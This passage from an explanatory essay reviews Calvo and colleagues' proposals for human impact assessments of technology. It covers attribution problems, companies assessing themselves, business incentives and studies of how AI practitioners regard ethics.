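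The assessment would cover effects on everyone involved, including effects on health, privacy, autonomy and democracy. It would draw on a diverse sample of users and include existing assessments of data protection and automated decisions where relevant. Calvo and his co-authors suggested the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* as the structure for the report. They expected IEEE's standards to be more detailed and technical, and wanted to require compliance with them as they emerged.

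It is less clear how far the proposal relies on law. In their comment, Calvo, Peters and Cave defend regulation against the charge that it slows innovation, arguing that few people would trust medicines without it. But they do not say which authority would demand an assessment, check it or stop a product that did badly. *As humanity's relationship with AI grows, experts call for protective framework*, Brogan's announcement for Imperial, goes further and describes a "new regulatory framework" for governments. One of Brogan's examples is an AI assistant that phones a restaurant to book a table. This raises the question of whether the assistant must tell the person who answers that it is a machine. A government could make that a legal duty, while a voluntary assessment could only recommend it.

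### Attribution, self-assessment and business models

Both methods face the same attribution problem as IEEE 7010. For example, Calvo's 2021 study of 1,358 people found more frustration of the need for autonomy in Israel, which had COVID-19 vaccine passports, than in the UK, which did not. The passports may have been the cause, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

One response is to measure effects closer to the product. Peters, Calvo and Ryan described an experiment in which other researchers turned an autonomy-supporting feature of an exercise game on and off. The feature affected how much people enjoyed the game and wanted to play again, and their sense of autonomy explained the effect. Companies could run many such tests cheaply. But a good result at the interface doesn't establish a good result in users' lives, because the model has separate levels so that designers can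 detect conflicts between them.

The life questionnaire is meant to close this gap by asking users whether the technology has affected them, but users may be mistaken about the cause. In 2018 Peters and colleagues argued that small improvements could add up across many products even if nobody could trace them to a particular one. That is a good reason to design carefully, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which company has caused harm.

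Leniency is a more serious problem for the human impact assessment, because a company that assesses its own product has an interest in choosing easy questions. Consulting users and following technical standards would help, but the proposal has no independent assessor. The design process has a similar weakness, since a written record of decisions restrains a company only if outsiders can see it.

Calvo and Cave later co-wrote a literature review that made much the same criticism. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) found that algorithmic impact assessments can become hurried checklists. According to the review, they largely fail to make organisations more accountable to the public. The organisation under assessment often decides what to examine, whose interests count and who may read the report. The review did not cover assessments under the 2020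 proposal, but that proposal would leave the same choices open unless a law settled them.

Even an honest assessment may recommend something that the company's business model rules out. In the 2020 interview Calvo replied that more companies were coming to see that their business models had to fit socially accepted values. He offered no evidence, and this was probably too hopeful. The 2024 review is more pessimistic. It cites Meta, which promised users transparency and control. Full control would let people avoid the content that keeps them watching, so the company offered milder measures, such as a button explaining why a post had appeared. The review also describes engineers whose employers judge them on speed and technical performance, which puts them at a disadvantage if they stop to consider ethics.

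To address the incentives directly, Sadek and colleagues suggested that a company agree on measures of success with the people its system affects, then use them to judge managers' performance. A manager whose bonus depended partly on users' wellbeing would have a reason to switch off a harmful feature. But senior executives would have to agree to this first, and designers cannot force them to.

Other research supports the emphasis on organisations. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, found that the barriers to responsible AI are systemic and that existing technical approaches are too narrow to deal with them. Ruster's suggestions include better design practices, which supports Calvo's approach, but also changes in organisational culture and new ways of holding people accountable.

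### Practitioners' attitudes

In 2023 Calvo and two Imperial colleagues, Malak Sadek and Céline Mougenot, published interviews with people who build conversational agents such as chatbots. According to the abstract on Imperial College London's website, these practitioners did not use the design processes described in academic literature and said they lacked tools for the social side of their work. Researchers' methods may go unused partly because they don't reach practitioners or don't suit their jobs.

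In *Closing the socio–technical gap in AI*, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) examined practitioners' attitudes. They argued that technical training teaches people to concentrate on technical problems, and that some working cultures encourage them to dismiss values as unimportant. They wanted practitioners to go beyond complying with rules and think about how their decisions affect others. But researchers had no standard way to measure whether a workshop or design tool had changed anyone's attitude, which made it hard to compare them. The article called for clearer measures.

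Other researchers have since produced something close to this. *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)* (2026) describes a questionnaire on attitudes towards the technical and sociotechnical infrastructure of software engineering, which its creators gave to 225 software professionals. It covers software work in general, so researchers would need to adapt it to test ethics training for AI developers. They would also need to record what those developers built after returning to work, because a workshop can improve attitudes while deadlines and targets stay the same.
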